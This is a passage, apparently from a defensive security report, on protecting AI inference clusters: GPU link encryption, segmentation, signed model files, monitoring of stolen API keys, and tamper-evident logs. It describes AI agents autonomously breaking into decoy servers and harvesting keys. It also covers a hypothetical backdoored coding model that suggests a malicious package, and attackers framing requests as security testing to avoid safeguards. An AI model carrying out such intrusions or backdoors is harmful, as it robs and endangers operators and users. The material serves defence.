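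Asad and Grunseid also measured the NVLink connections separately. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11% to 18% and increased the time for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, about 16%, although the paper's table gives 10%.

Customers would notice less than this, because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. With NVIDIA's full confidential mode on, a well-configured service generating 2,048-token answers lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because prefill makes up more of the work and requires more traffic between GPUs. A service that mostly sends a coding agent short commands such as `npm install lodash` may therefore lose a larger share of its throughput than a chatbot that writes long answers.

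Poor software settings can cost more than encrypting the data. Every command to the GPU also travels over an encrypted channel in this mode and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each decoding step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This made a 4.5-millisecond step about 50% longer. Grouping commands and moving some copying into the background brought the loss below 1% on a single GPU.

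Copies between the main processor and a GPU slowed much more in confidential mode, from 51.6 GB per second to between 3.5 and 10, depending on the test. This has little effect on a service that loads a model once and keeps it in memory, but it slows one that keeps swapping models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput in a service that swaps models was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode.

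Confidential mode also blocks direct RDMA between a GPU and the network card, so a KV cache has to pass through the main processors at both ends. At 10 GB per second, the 1.8 GB cache would take at least 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.036 seconds on an unobstructed 400-gigabit link. Asad and Grunseid didn't test this arrangement, but they expect TDISP, a new standard for attaching devices to enclaves, to remove the detour once hardware supports it.

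### Limiting who can connect and where data can go

*Segmentation* divides a network into zones with a firewall between them. The provider might put its model servers in one zone and let only the gateway reach their API port. The model servers can exchange KV caches with one another, but an office laptop can't connect to any of them. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the attacker still has to get past the firewall to reach an unauthenticated PyTorch port.

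Rules for outbound traffic limit what an attacker can do after a break-in. A tutorial on SitePoint, a website for developers, recommends blocking all outbound connections from the inference network by default, because an intruder could otherwise copy the model's weights to an outside server. Copying 397 GB of weights would take about 53 minutes at one gigabit per second. If the firewall also capped outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, it would take almost four days, giving staff time to notice.

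The firewall rules have to name destinations, because port numbers aren't enough. In the second Ray campaign, infected machines downloaded updates from GitLab and later GitHub, and sent their mining traffic over TLS on port 443, which ordinary websites also use. A firewall that allowed all traffic on port 443 would have let both the downloads and the mining traffic through. A list of approved sites that included GitHub would still have permitted the later downloads. Model servers rarely need GitHub, so staff can download software on another machine, check it and copy it across.

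Customers can also make a server open connections. Some models accept the address of an image, and the server fetches the image from there. A customer could instead supply an internal address and use the server to reach a machine that outsiders can't. vLLM lets operators list the permitted domains and refuse redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted site to a forbidden address.

A *service mesh* applies such rules to individual programs. In a common design, a small proxy called a sidecar runs beside each program. The proxies set up mutual TLS, renew the certificates and enforce policies such as "only the gateway may call the model server", so developers don't have to write any of this into their programs. Istio and Linkerd are widely used meshes. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes similar automation for Ray clusters, in which the platform isolates the network and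 manages the certificates.

Every call in a sidecar design passes through two proxies, one at each end, which adds delay. Service meshes without sidecars can reduce that delay considerably, according to a benchmark cited in *Technical Report*. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive-Controlled Mutual TLS for Large Language Model Systems* that fixed TLS settings suit AI services poorly because traffic comes in bursts and the set of servers keeps changing. They propose adjusting certificate renewal and session reuse to the current load and risk. Such a system would need firm minimum settings, or an attacker could weaken the protection by creating load.

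A service mesh usually doesn't cover RDMA or NVLink, because that traffic never passes through its proxies. The 1.8 GB cache crossing the network may therefore be unprotected even when a dashboard shows mutual TLS on every service.

### A model file altered before it was sent

Suppose an attacker steals a credential for the provider's file storage and replaces a coding model's weights with a version they retrained to suggest `lodosh` whenever a build fails. When a model server later downloads the file over TLS 1.3, the storage service's certificate is genuine and every record's tag matches. TLS does not detect the replacement because it protects the file only from the moment the storage service sends it.

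A digital signature lets a server detect whether a model file has been changed. After testing a model, the release team signs the file with a key kept outside the storage system, and the server checks the signature before loading the model. A plain checksum stored next to the file wouldn't work, because an attacker could replace both.

The signature should also cover the settings and prompt templates that come with the weights, since changing these can change the answers. The server has to load the same copy it checked. If it reads the file again from shared storage, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The server also needs a list of current versions, or an attacker could bring back an old model with a valid signature and a known fault.

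PyTorch's security policy warns that "models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends safetensors, a format designed to hold weights without code. TorchServe, a model server that PyTorch no longer maintains, runs Python code packaged with the model, so its *Security Policy* tells users to verify where each package came from.

Model files still need signatures, even in safer formats. The weights that suggest `lodosh` could be stored in a valid safetensors file, and a loader can't detect bad advice in a list of numbers. Loaders can also miss simpler faults. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a library for another kind of machine-learning model, says the developers can't practically check a model file for every possible problem.

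A signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the approval was sound. In the October attack, LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key on a separate system that training staff can't control, and by testing the exact file it is about to sign.

### Does an isolated cluster need internal encryption?

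Engineers have some good reasons to rely on network isolation and leave internal links unencrypted. Isolation would have kept outsiders away from the vulnerable ZeroMQ ports and the exposed Ray clusters, while encryption alone would not. It also adds no work to each transfer between GPUs, and the developers of PyTorch, vLLM and Ray all tell operators to rely on it.

Operators often believe a cluster is isolated when it isn't. vLLM's private address setting didn't keep its port private, and the owners of exposed Ray servers may have assumed that a firewall protected them. Internet scans find many clusters whose isolation has failed, but they can't measure the failure rate because they don't detect the clusters that are properly isolated.

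Isolation also offers little protection once an attacker is inside the network. A compromised server on a modern network doesn't automatically receive its neighbours' traffic, but it may be able to redirect that traffic to itself, and someone who controls a switch can copy all the traffic passing through it. Encryption with authentication keeps these attackers from reading or changing data on the links, but not on servers they already control.

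Operators can decide link by link whether to encrypt. Control messages and web-style calls should have mutual TLS even in an isolated cluster, because the data is small and an attacker can use a forged message to take over a server. KV caches need encryption in the network card if they leave the building or cross equipment that other companies use. NVLink traffic stays inside one machine or rack, so a company that owns the hardware and controls the room can reasonably leave it unencrypted.

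A provider that promises customers it cannot read their prompts must encrypt every link that carries readable data outside a protected chip, because the people it has to keep out include its own staff and its data-centre landlord.

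## Monitoring: what to record and what it can catch

*Monitoring* means recording what happens in a system and checking those records for signs of an attack. A thief with a copy of the developer's API key can pass every check the provider makes before accepting a request. Only the pattern of use looks different. For example, the requests might come from another country at three in the morning, hundreds of times faster than usual.

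Prevention stops an attack whether or not anybody notices it, as when the laptop's TLS software rejects an altered tool call. Monitoring is for the attacks that prevention doesn't stop. *Detection* is noticing such an attack, and *response* is what people or software then do about it, such as revoking a key. Detection does little good without a response. LiteLLM's staff, for example, noticed their leaked master key but never revoked it.

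### What each layer can record

| Record | Usual place | An attack it can reveal | An attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection metadata: addresses, times, volumes | Firewall, gateway | A hijacked server that keeps contacting a cryptocurrency-mining service | Someone who only copies packets |
| Caller identity: which credential, from where | Gateway, authorization server | A key used from a country where the company has no staff | Malware on the developer's own laptop |
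| Request counts and cost | Gateway, provider's billing system | A stolen key that someone is reselling | A thief who takes $10 a day |
| Prompts and answers | Gateway, model server | One prompt template arriving from hundreds of accounts | A router that changes an answer after the provider has logged it |
| Tool calls | Laptop, tool servers | `npm install lodosh` | A harmful code edit inside a permitted call |
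| Administrative changes | Cloud account, gateway | A new key, a raised spending cap, logging turned off | An administrator who misuses access they need every day |

The café owner who copies encrypted packets doesn't appear in any of these records, because copying doesn't change what reaches the service. Only encryption helps against that attacker, and it has to be in place before the copying starts.

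An investigator can follow one request through the service only if the gateway, the scheduler, the model server and any tools all log the same request ID. Each entry should identify the credential by a short label and never include the credential itself, because anyone who can read the logs could use any working key in them.

Storing the text of prompts separately from the metadata also helps, because the operator can then cheaply keep the metadata for a year and delete the far more sensitive text after a few weeks. If a service handles a million requests a day, each with 500 bytes of metadata and 22 KB of text, a year of metadata takes up about 180 GB and a year of text about 8 TB.

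### From a stolen key to an investigation

Suppose the developer's key usually sends about 200 requests on a weekday, costing about $20 in total. The requests go to two coding models and come from the company's VPN during office hours. Now suppose a thief gets the key on a Sunday night.

1. **Testing.** The thief checks what the key is good for. O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account, summarizes research by the company Datadog on how thieves do this with stolen AWS credentials. They confirm that the credential works, list the available models in several regions and send a "ping" prompt capped at four tokens. Some also look up how much credit the account has. All of this costs next to nothing, so a spending alarm stays quiet. But the developer's agent has never asked for a list of models, and a rule that looks for first-time actions can catch that.
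2. **Alert.** Heavy use begins a few minutes later. The address is new, the hour is unusual and the spending is far above normal. The alert has to come from the provider's records, because the thief contacts the provider directly and the company's gateway sees none of it. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* makes the same point in its advice to watch for unfamiliar addresses, unusual models and spending spikes at the provider.
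3. **Suspension.** Software suspends the key at once, without waiting for a person. Staff can undo a suspension in seconds if the alert was wrong.
4. **Revocation.** Someone asks the developer whether the requests were theirs. They weren't, so the company revokes the key permanently and issues another.
5. **Investigation.** Staff search the logs for everything the key did, including any credentials it created and any stored conversations it opened. They also look for the leak itself, because a new key placed in the same public file will meet the same end.

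The cost of a delay is easy to estimate:

loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to act)

At nearly $1 million in eight hours, or about $2,083 a minute, two delays totaling ten minutes cost about $21,000, or 2% of the total. If the alarm relies on billing data that arrives an hour late, the total delay grows to 70 minutes and the loss to $146,000. An email that staff read eight hours later comes too late to prevent any of the loss. The alarm should therefore count requests and tokens as they arrive.

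### False alarms and patient thieves

Suppose a company checks each of its 1,000 API keys every hour, or 24,000 checks a day. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff get 24 false alarms a day. If one key is stolen each month, that is more than 700 false alarms for each real theft.

Requiring two signals at once, such as a new address and unusual spending, sharply reduces the number of false alarms. If each rule were wrong 0.1% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a false alarm would occur about once every six weeks. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, a developer who demonstrates the agent at a conference will set off both rules. Requiring both signals also catches fewer thieves, because it misses those who set off only one rule.

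Lists of known bad addresses can lead organizations to block harmless services. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless service in December. It tells organizations to check an address before blocking it. The alert also describes program names containing "artex", the name of an attack tool, but warns that attackers may change the names their programs present. A rule that looks for "artex" will miss programs that no longer use that word in their names.

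Decoys, like the canary credentials that exposed dishonest routers, produce very few false alarms. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the researcher hrbrmstr describes placing files that appear to hold cloud credentials on a group of decoy servers. If a thief copies a file and tries its credentials on AWS, an alert goes out, and the server's records show the address the thief used. A company can leave the same bait in a private repository, but a thief who uses only the real key won't trigger the alert.

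Patient thieves are harder to catch. Suppose someone takes only $10 a day from a key that normally costs $20 a day, and the alarm is set at $40. A daily limit never triggers. A running total of the excess does, eventually:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + spending today − $25)

On a normal $20 day, the total stays at zero. If a thief adds $10 a day, spending is $30 and the total rises by $5 a day, so an alarm set at a total of $40 goes off on the eighth day, after a loss of $80. The $5 allowance above normal keeps ordinary variation from building up. A thief who takes $4 a day can stay under that allowance indefinitely, but few resellers could live on that from one key. They would need thousands of keys, and the provider may then be able to see the pattern across accounts, even though no single customer can.

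An intrusion can also last for days and include very fast bursts of activity. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs an AI-run intrusion from AWS's log of account activity. The attacker used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days, and in one burst made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. No person works at that speed, but ordinary deployment software does, so such a burst is much stronger evidence of an intrusion when the identity belongs to an employee than when it belongs to a program.

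### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

Microsoft (2026) described attacks on three kinds of AI software: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server (which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents) and Kestra (which runs scheduled workflows). The attackers got in by different routes, and none needed to break TLS.

On the LiteLLM machine, the gateway program began starting command shells and Python scripts, which it does not need to do to forward requests to models. Microsoft calls this the earliest high-value sign. One script read `/proc/1/environ`, where Linux lists the settings of a container's main program. These settings included provider keys, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database. The script tried three download tools in turn to send them out, in case one was missing or a firewall blocked it. The attackers later used the database password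 to copy the gateway's stored provider details and customer keys, and they also set up cryptocurrency mining.

The RAGFlow attacker was quieter, first having the server fetch a web address the attacker had supplied, which showed that the server would make outbound connections on request. The attacker didn't run code on the server until several days later, so an alert on that one odd connection could have given staff time to act. The code attached itself to the page where users enter their provider keys, copied each new key as they typed it, and suppressed its own errors so that the page kept working.

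An operator who suspected a leak and entered a new provider key in RAGFlow would have given the attacker that key. Operators should revoke the old key immediately but enter the new one only on a rebuilt server.

In the Kestra case, the attacker probably bypassed the login and then submitted a workflow that opened a shell. Kestra normally runs workflows, so a log of workflows alone would have looked fairly ordinary. The attacker used the shell to read the settings of other containers on the machine and download mining software. Later, the attacker stored stolen data in Kestra's own database, which left fewer suspicious files.

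A log of model requests would have shown little of this, because the attackers worked on the underlying machines. Microsoft found them by recording which programs started other programs, what files they read and where they connected. Any one of these events may be an administrator at work. Microsoft is more confident that it has found an attack when the gateway starts a script, the script reads secrets, and the machine then contacts an unfamiliar address. This is sensible advice, but Microsoft sells the monitoring software involved and doesn't report how many false alarms the combination produces. Several of its published search rules also match particular addresses and file paths, which an attacker can change in minutes.

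Monitoring can also reveal an attacker without anyone reading prompts, even when the traffic is encrypted. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a machine called LiteLLM-Proxy that the security company Darktrace caught mining cryptocurrency in June 2026. The traffic ran over port 443, which websites normally use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar traffic elsewhere in the network exposed it. A day later, Darktrace flagged a separate user account for making a request that the account had not made in at least three months.

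### What attackers' agents sent to Amazon's decoys

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 on attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out break-ins. From 3 October to 5 November, some of Amazon's decoy servers imitated model APIs. The attackers' agents used these servers as a free model, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool-call history and notes on what they had found.

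Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarizes the contents, which covered hundreds of targets. In one campaign, agents looked for exposed gateways and chat tools, such as LiteLLM, One API and Dify, and took the provider keys stored inside them. They graded each find as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a key that made a working call, or level 3 for a measurable gain, such as a balance to spend. Working keys were pooled to pay for the models used to hunt for more keys.

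The agents treated keys that had been public for over 30 days as nearly worthless, presumably because most owners have revoked them by then. But LiteLLM's leaked key lasted far longer.

These records are unusually detailed, but they are the agents' own notes. An agent can record a success that never happened, and Amazon did not have the victims' logs to check the notes against. The decoys also attracted only attackers willing to send their plans to a server they knew nothing about, the same mistake as sending `billing.js` through an anonymous router. More careful groups run their own models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) had already reported in September that decoys run by Wiz were recording credential theft and mining on the same kinds of software, so ARTEX users are not the only attackers interested in gateways.

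Amazon published a second set of results on 3 December. This time a decoy posed as an MCP server with tools that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, gives the timing:

| Time | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 348 milliseconds after reading the tool list | Picked out the tool that returned credentials |
| Within 10 seconds | Tested the credentials and opened a second connection |
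| Within 12.7 minutes | Completed 94 actions, including a request for a key to Amazon's model service |

Amazon has only moderate confidence that the intruder was an AI agent, since a well-written script could be as fast, but the distinction matters little to a defender. At a steady pace, the intruder would have finished about 74 of the 94 actions before a ten-minute alarm alerted anyone. Ten minutes is soon enough if the intruder is only running up a bill, but it is also enough time to copy data or create new accounts. In those cases, software has to cut off the credential automatically. A planted decoy credential would have set off an alarm within ten seconds.

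Attack attempts on AI systems also rose by about 800% in six months, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026). Faisal reports 680,000 attempts in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, while attempts on other technology rose by 80%. One attacker can make thousands of attempts, so these numbers don't show a ninefold increase in attackers. The time to first attack is more useful to an operator. In 2026, an exploit aimed at AI software reached a new decoy after a median of 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024, so logging has to be on before a server first connects to the internet.

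An attacking agent's speed can also help defenders detect it. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes these attacks as noisy. The FBI lists the typical signs as very fast decisions, failed requests retried moments later in altered form, and immediate use of newly found credentials. An intruder who slowed the agent to a human pace would avoid these signs but lose much of the advantage of using an agent.

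### Sixteen million requests that looked normal

Sometimes no single request is suspicious. *Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by buying access and saving the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

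| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could send in a few days. One example prompt from Anthropic asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write the same thing. Each request arrived over valid TLS with a valid key, and any rate limit it would have broken would be too strict for normal customers. At 60 requests a day each, 20,000 accounts could collect 13 million exchanges in 11 days, and Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The reseller mixed the copying with other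 customers' traffic, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic found the evidence only by comparing accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt, tens of thousands in total, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours.

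Anthropic is the injured party here and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It doesn't publish the underlying records, the rate of false alarms or the number of honest accounts it banned by mistake. Its high confidence about which companies were responsible rests partly on details of the requests that outsiders can't check. The detection method is still convincing, because coordination across accounts is hard to hide and hard to explain innocently. A provider can also do much of this with metadata. Anthropic could see shared payments and timing without reading any of the text, but it would need to read the prompts to spot the repeated template.

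### Logs that an insider cannot quietly edit

An intruder with administrator rights can delete the log entries that describe the intrusion. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes visible. It links its entries in a chain of hashes, as AEX does with the pieces of a streamed answer, so changing one entry changes every later hash. Someone with administrator rights could quickly recompute those hashes, so every minute the logging system sends its newest hash to a separate account or company, where that person can't alter it. If someone then rewrites the log or cuts off its last hour, it will no longer match the saved hashes.

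Entries from the past minute can still be changed. The log also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, so turning off logging should raise an alert somewhere else. Certificate Transparency arranges its hashes in a tree instead, so a log's operator can prove that it contains a particular entry without showing the rest. For a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

A log that nobody can edit may conflict with a customer's right to have their data deleted. One way to avoid this is to encrypt each prompt with its own key and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the log's hash chain. Deleting the key makes the prompt unreadable, but the chain can still be verified.

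### Should the provider be able to read the prompts?

Prompt logs help investigators, but they are also valuable to thieves because they may hold source code, medical details and passwords from thousands of customers in one place. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also leave prompt logs on users' own machines. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected a large number of these logs and used them to study how criminals work with AI, and a criminal could learn just as much about honest developers from their logs.

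A strong argument for letting providers read traffic is that the customer is sometimes the attacker. A company can monitor its own staff, but a gang that uses a model to plan break-ins will not report itself, and the people it harms never agreed to any privacy terms. Amazon learned about the hunt for keys only because it could read what the agents sent. If the prompts had been encrypted, it would have seen a series of requests from a few addresses, but not the targets.

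Sealed traffic, which the provider can't read, is better protected than traffic the provider only promises not to read. An employee can break that promise, a hacker can ignore it, and a court can override it. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. Some leaks also can't be fixed afterward, because a patient's diagnosis can't be replaced the way a company's key can.

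Screening also loses some of its value if attackers can switch to another model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) finds that DeepSeek's low-cost models dominate ARTEX use, partly because they showed no visible safeguards when attackers described the work as security testing. Anyone can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests. But the strongest models are not open-weight, and for those the provider's screening may be the only check.

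Whether to seal traffic or screen it should probably depend on who the customers are. Sealed traffic suits a hospital with a contract and a verified identity, because its prompts are very sensitive and it is unlikely to use the service for crime. A provider has much stronger reasons to screen if anyone can sign up with an email address. Several compromises reduce what the provider and the customer each give up.

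*Short retention* limits how much a thief can take. A break-in exposes about a twelfth as much text if you keep prompts for 30 days instead of a year. But logs have to last longer than it takes to discover an attack. A seven-day log would have lost the first nine days of the 16-day intrusion that Elastic studied by the time it ended.

*Redaction* removes names, passwords and similar details before the software writes the log. It works well for API keys with a fixed prefix and poorly for a sentence that identifies someone without naming them. It can also remove information an investigator needs, so some services replace each name with a consistent label. The investigator can then see that two prompts concern the same person without learning who that person is.

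*Metadata-only alerts* use addresses, timing, volumes and payments. They would catch the resold key, the mining gateway and some of the coordinated accounts, but they can't distinguish a request for help with `billing.js` from a request for help breaking into a bank.

*Screening inside an enclave* comes closest to serving both the provider and its clients. A second program runs beside the model in the protected hardware, reads each prompt and releases only a verdict, such as "possible malware", so the provider's staff never see the text. The screening program has to be part of the software that clients verify through attestation. Otherwise, the provider could secretly change it to look for, say, union organizing instead of malware. Even without such a change, a verdict reveals something about the prompt, so the list of categories should be short and public.

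The enclave creates two further problems. Nobody can tell whether a verdict was a false alarm without seeing the prompt, so a wrongly flagged customer may have to disclose it to prove the mistake. A program that examines one prompt at a time would also have missed the copying of Claude. To detect it, the enclaves would have to compare prompts across accounts, which means storing information about those prompts for longer than a single request.

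### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a prompt about an identifiable person is personal data, and an IP address in a connection log often is too. A service may collect such data only for a stated purpose and with a legal basis. It must keep no more than it needs for that purpose and delete the data afterwards, though the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. People can ask for a copy of their data or, in many situations, for its deletion, and both requests can cover logs.

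The GDPR also requires appropriate security. After a breach of personal data, the organization responsible must notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without records of which files an intruder opened, the organization can't tell whose data was involved and may have to assume that the intruder opened every file within reach.

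Other rules require logging directly. An EU regulation from 2024 requires cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital business to monitor and log activity on their systems, keep the logs for a period fixed in advance, and protect them against unauthorized access or changes. In the United States, duties depend more on the sector. The security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires hospitals and the companies that process patient data for them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. A record of who opened which conversation can serve that purpose without storing a second copy of the conversation.

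The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. It also requires companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for at least six months. The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so companies that run such systems need to check which date now applies.
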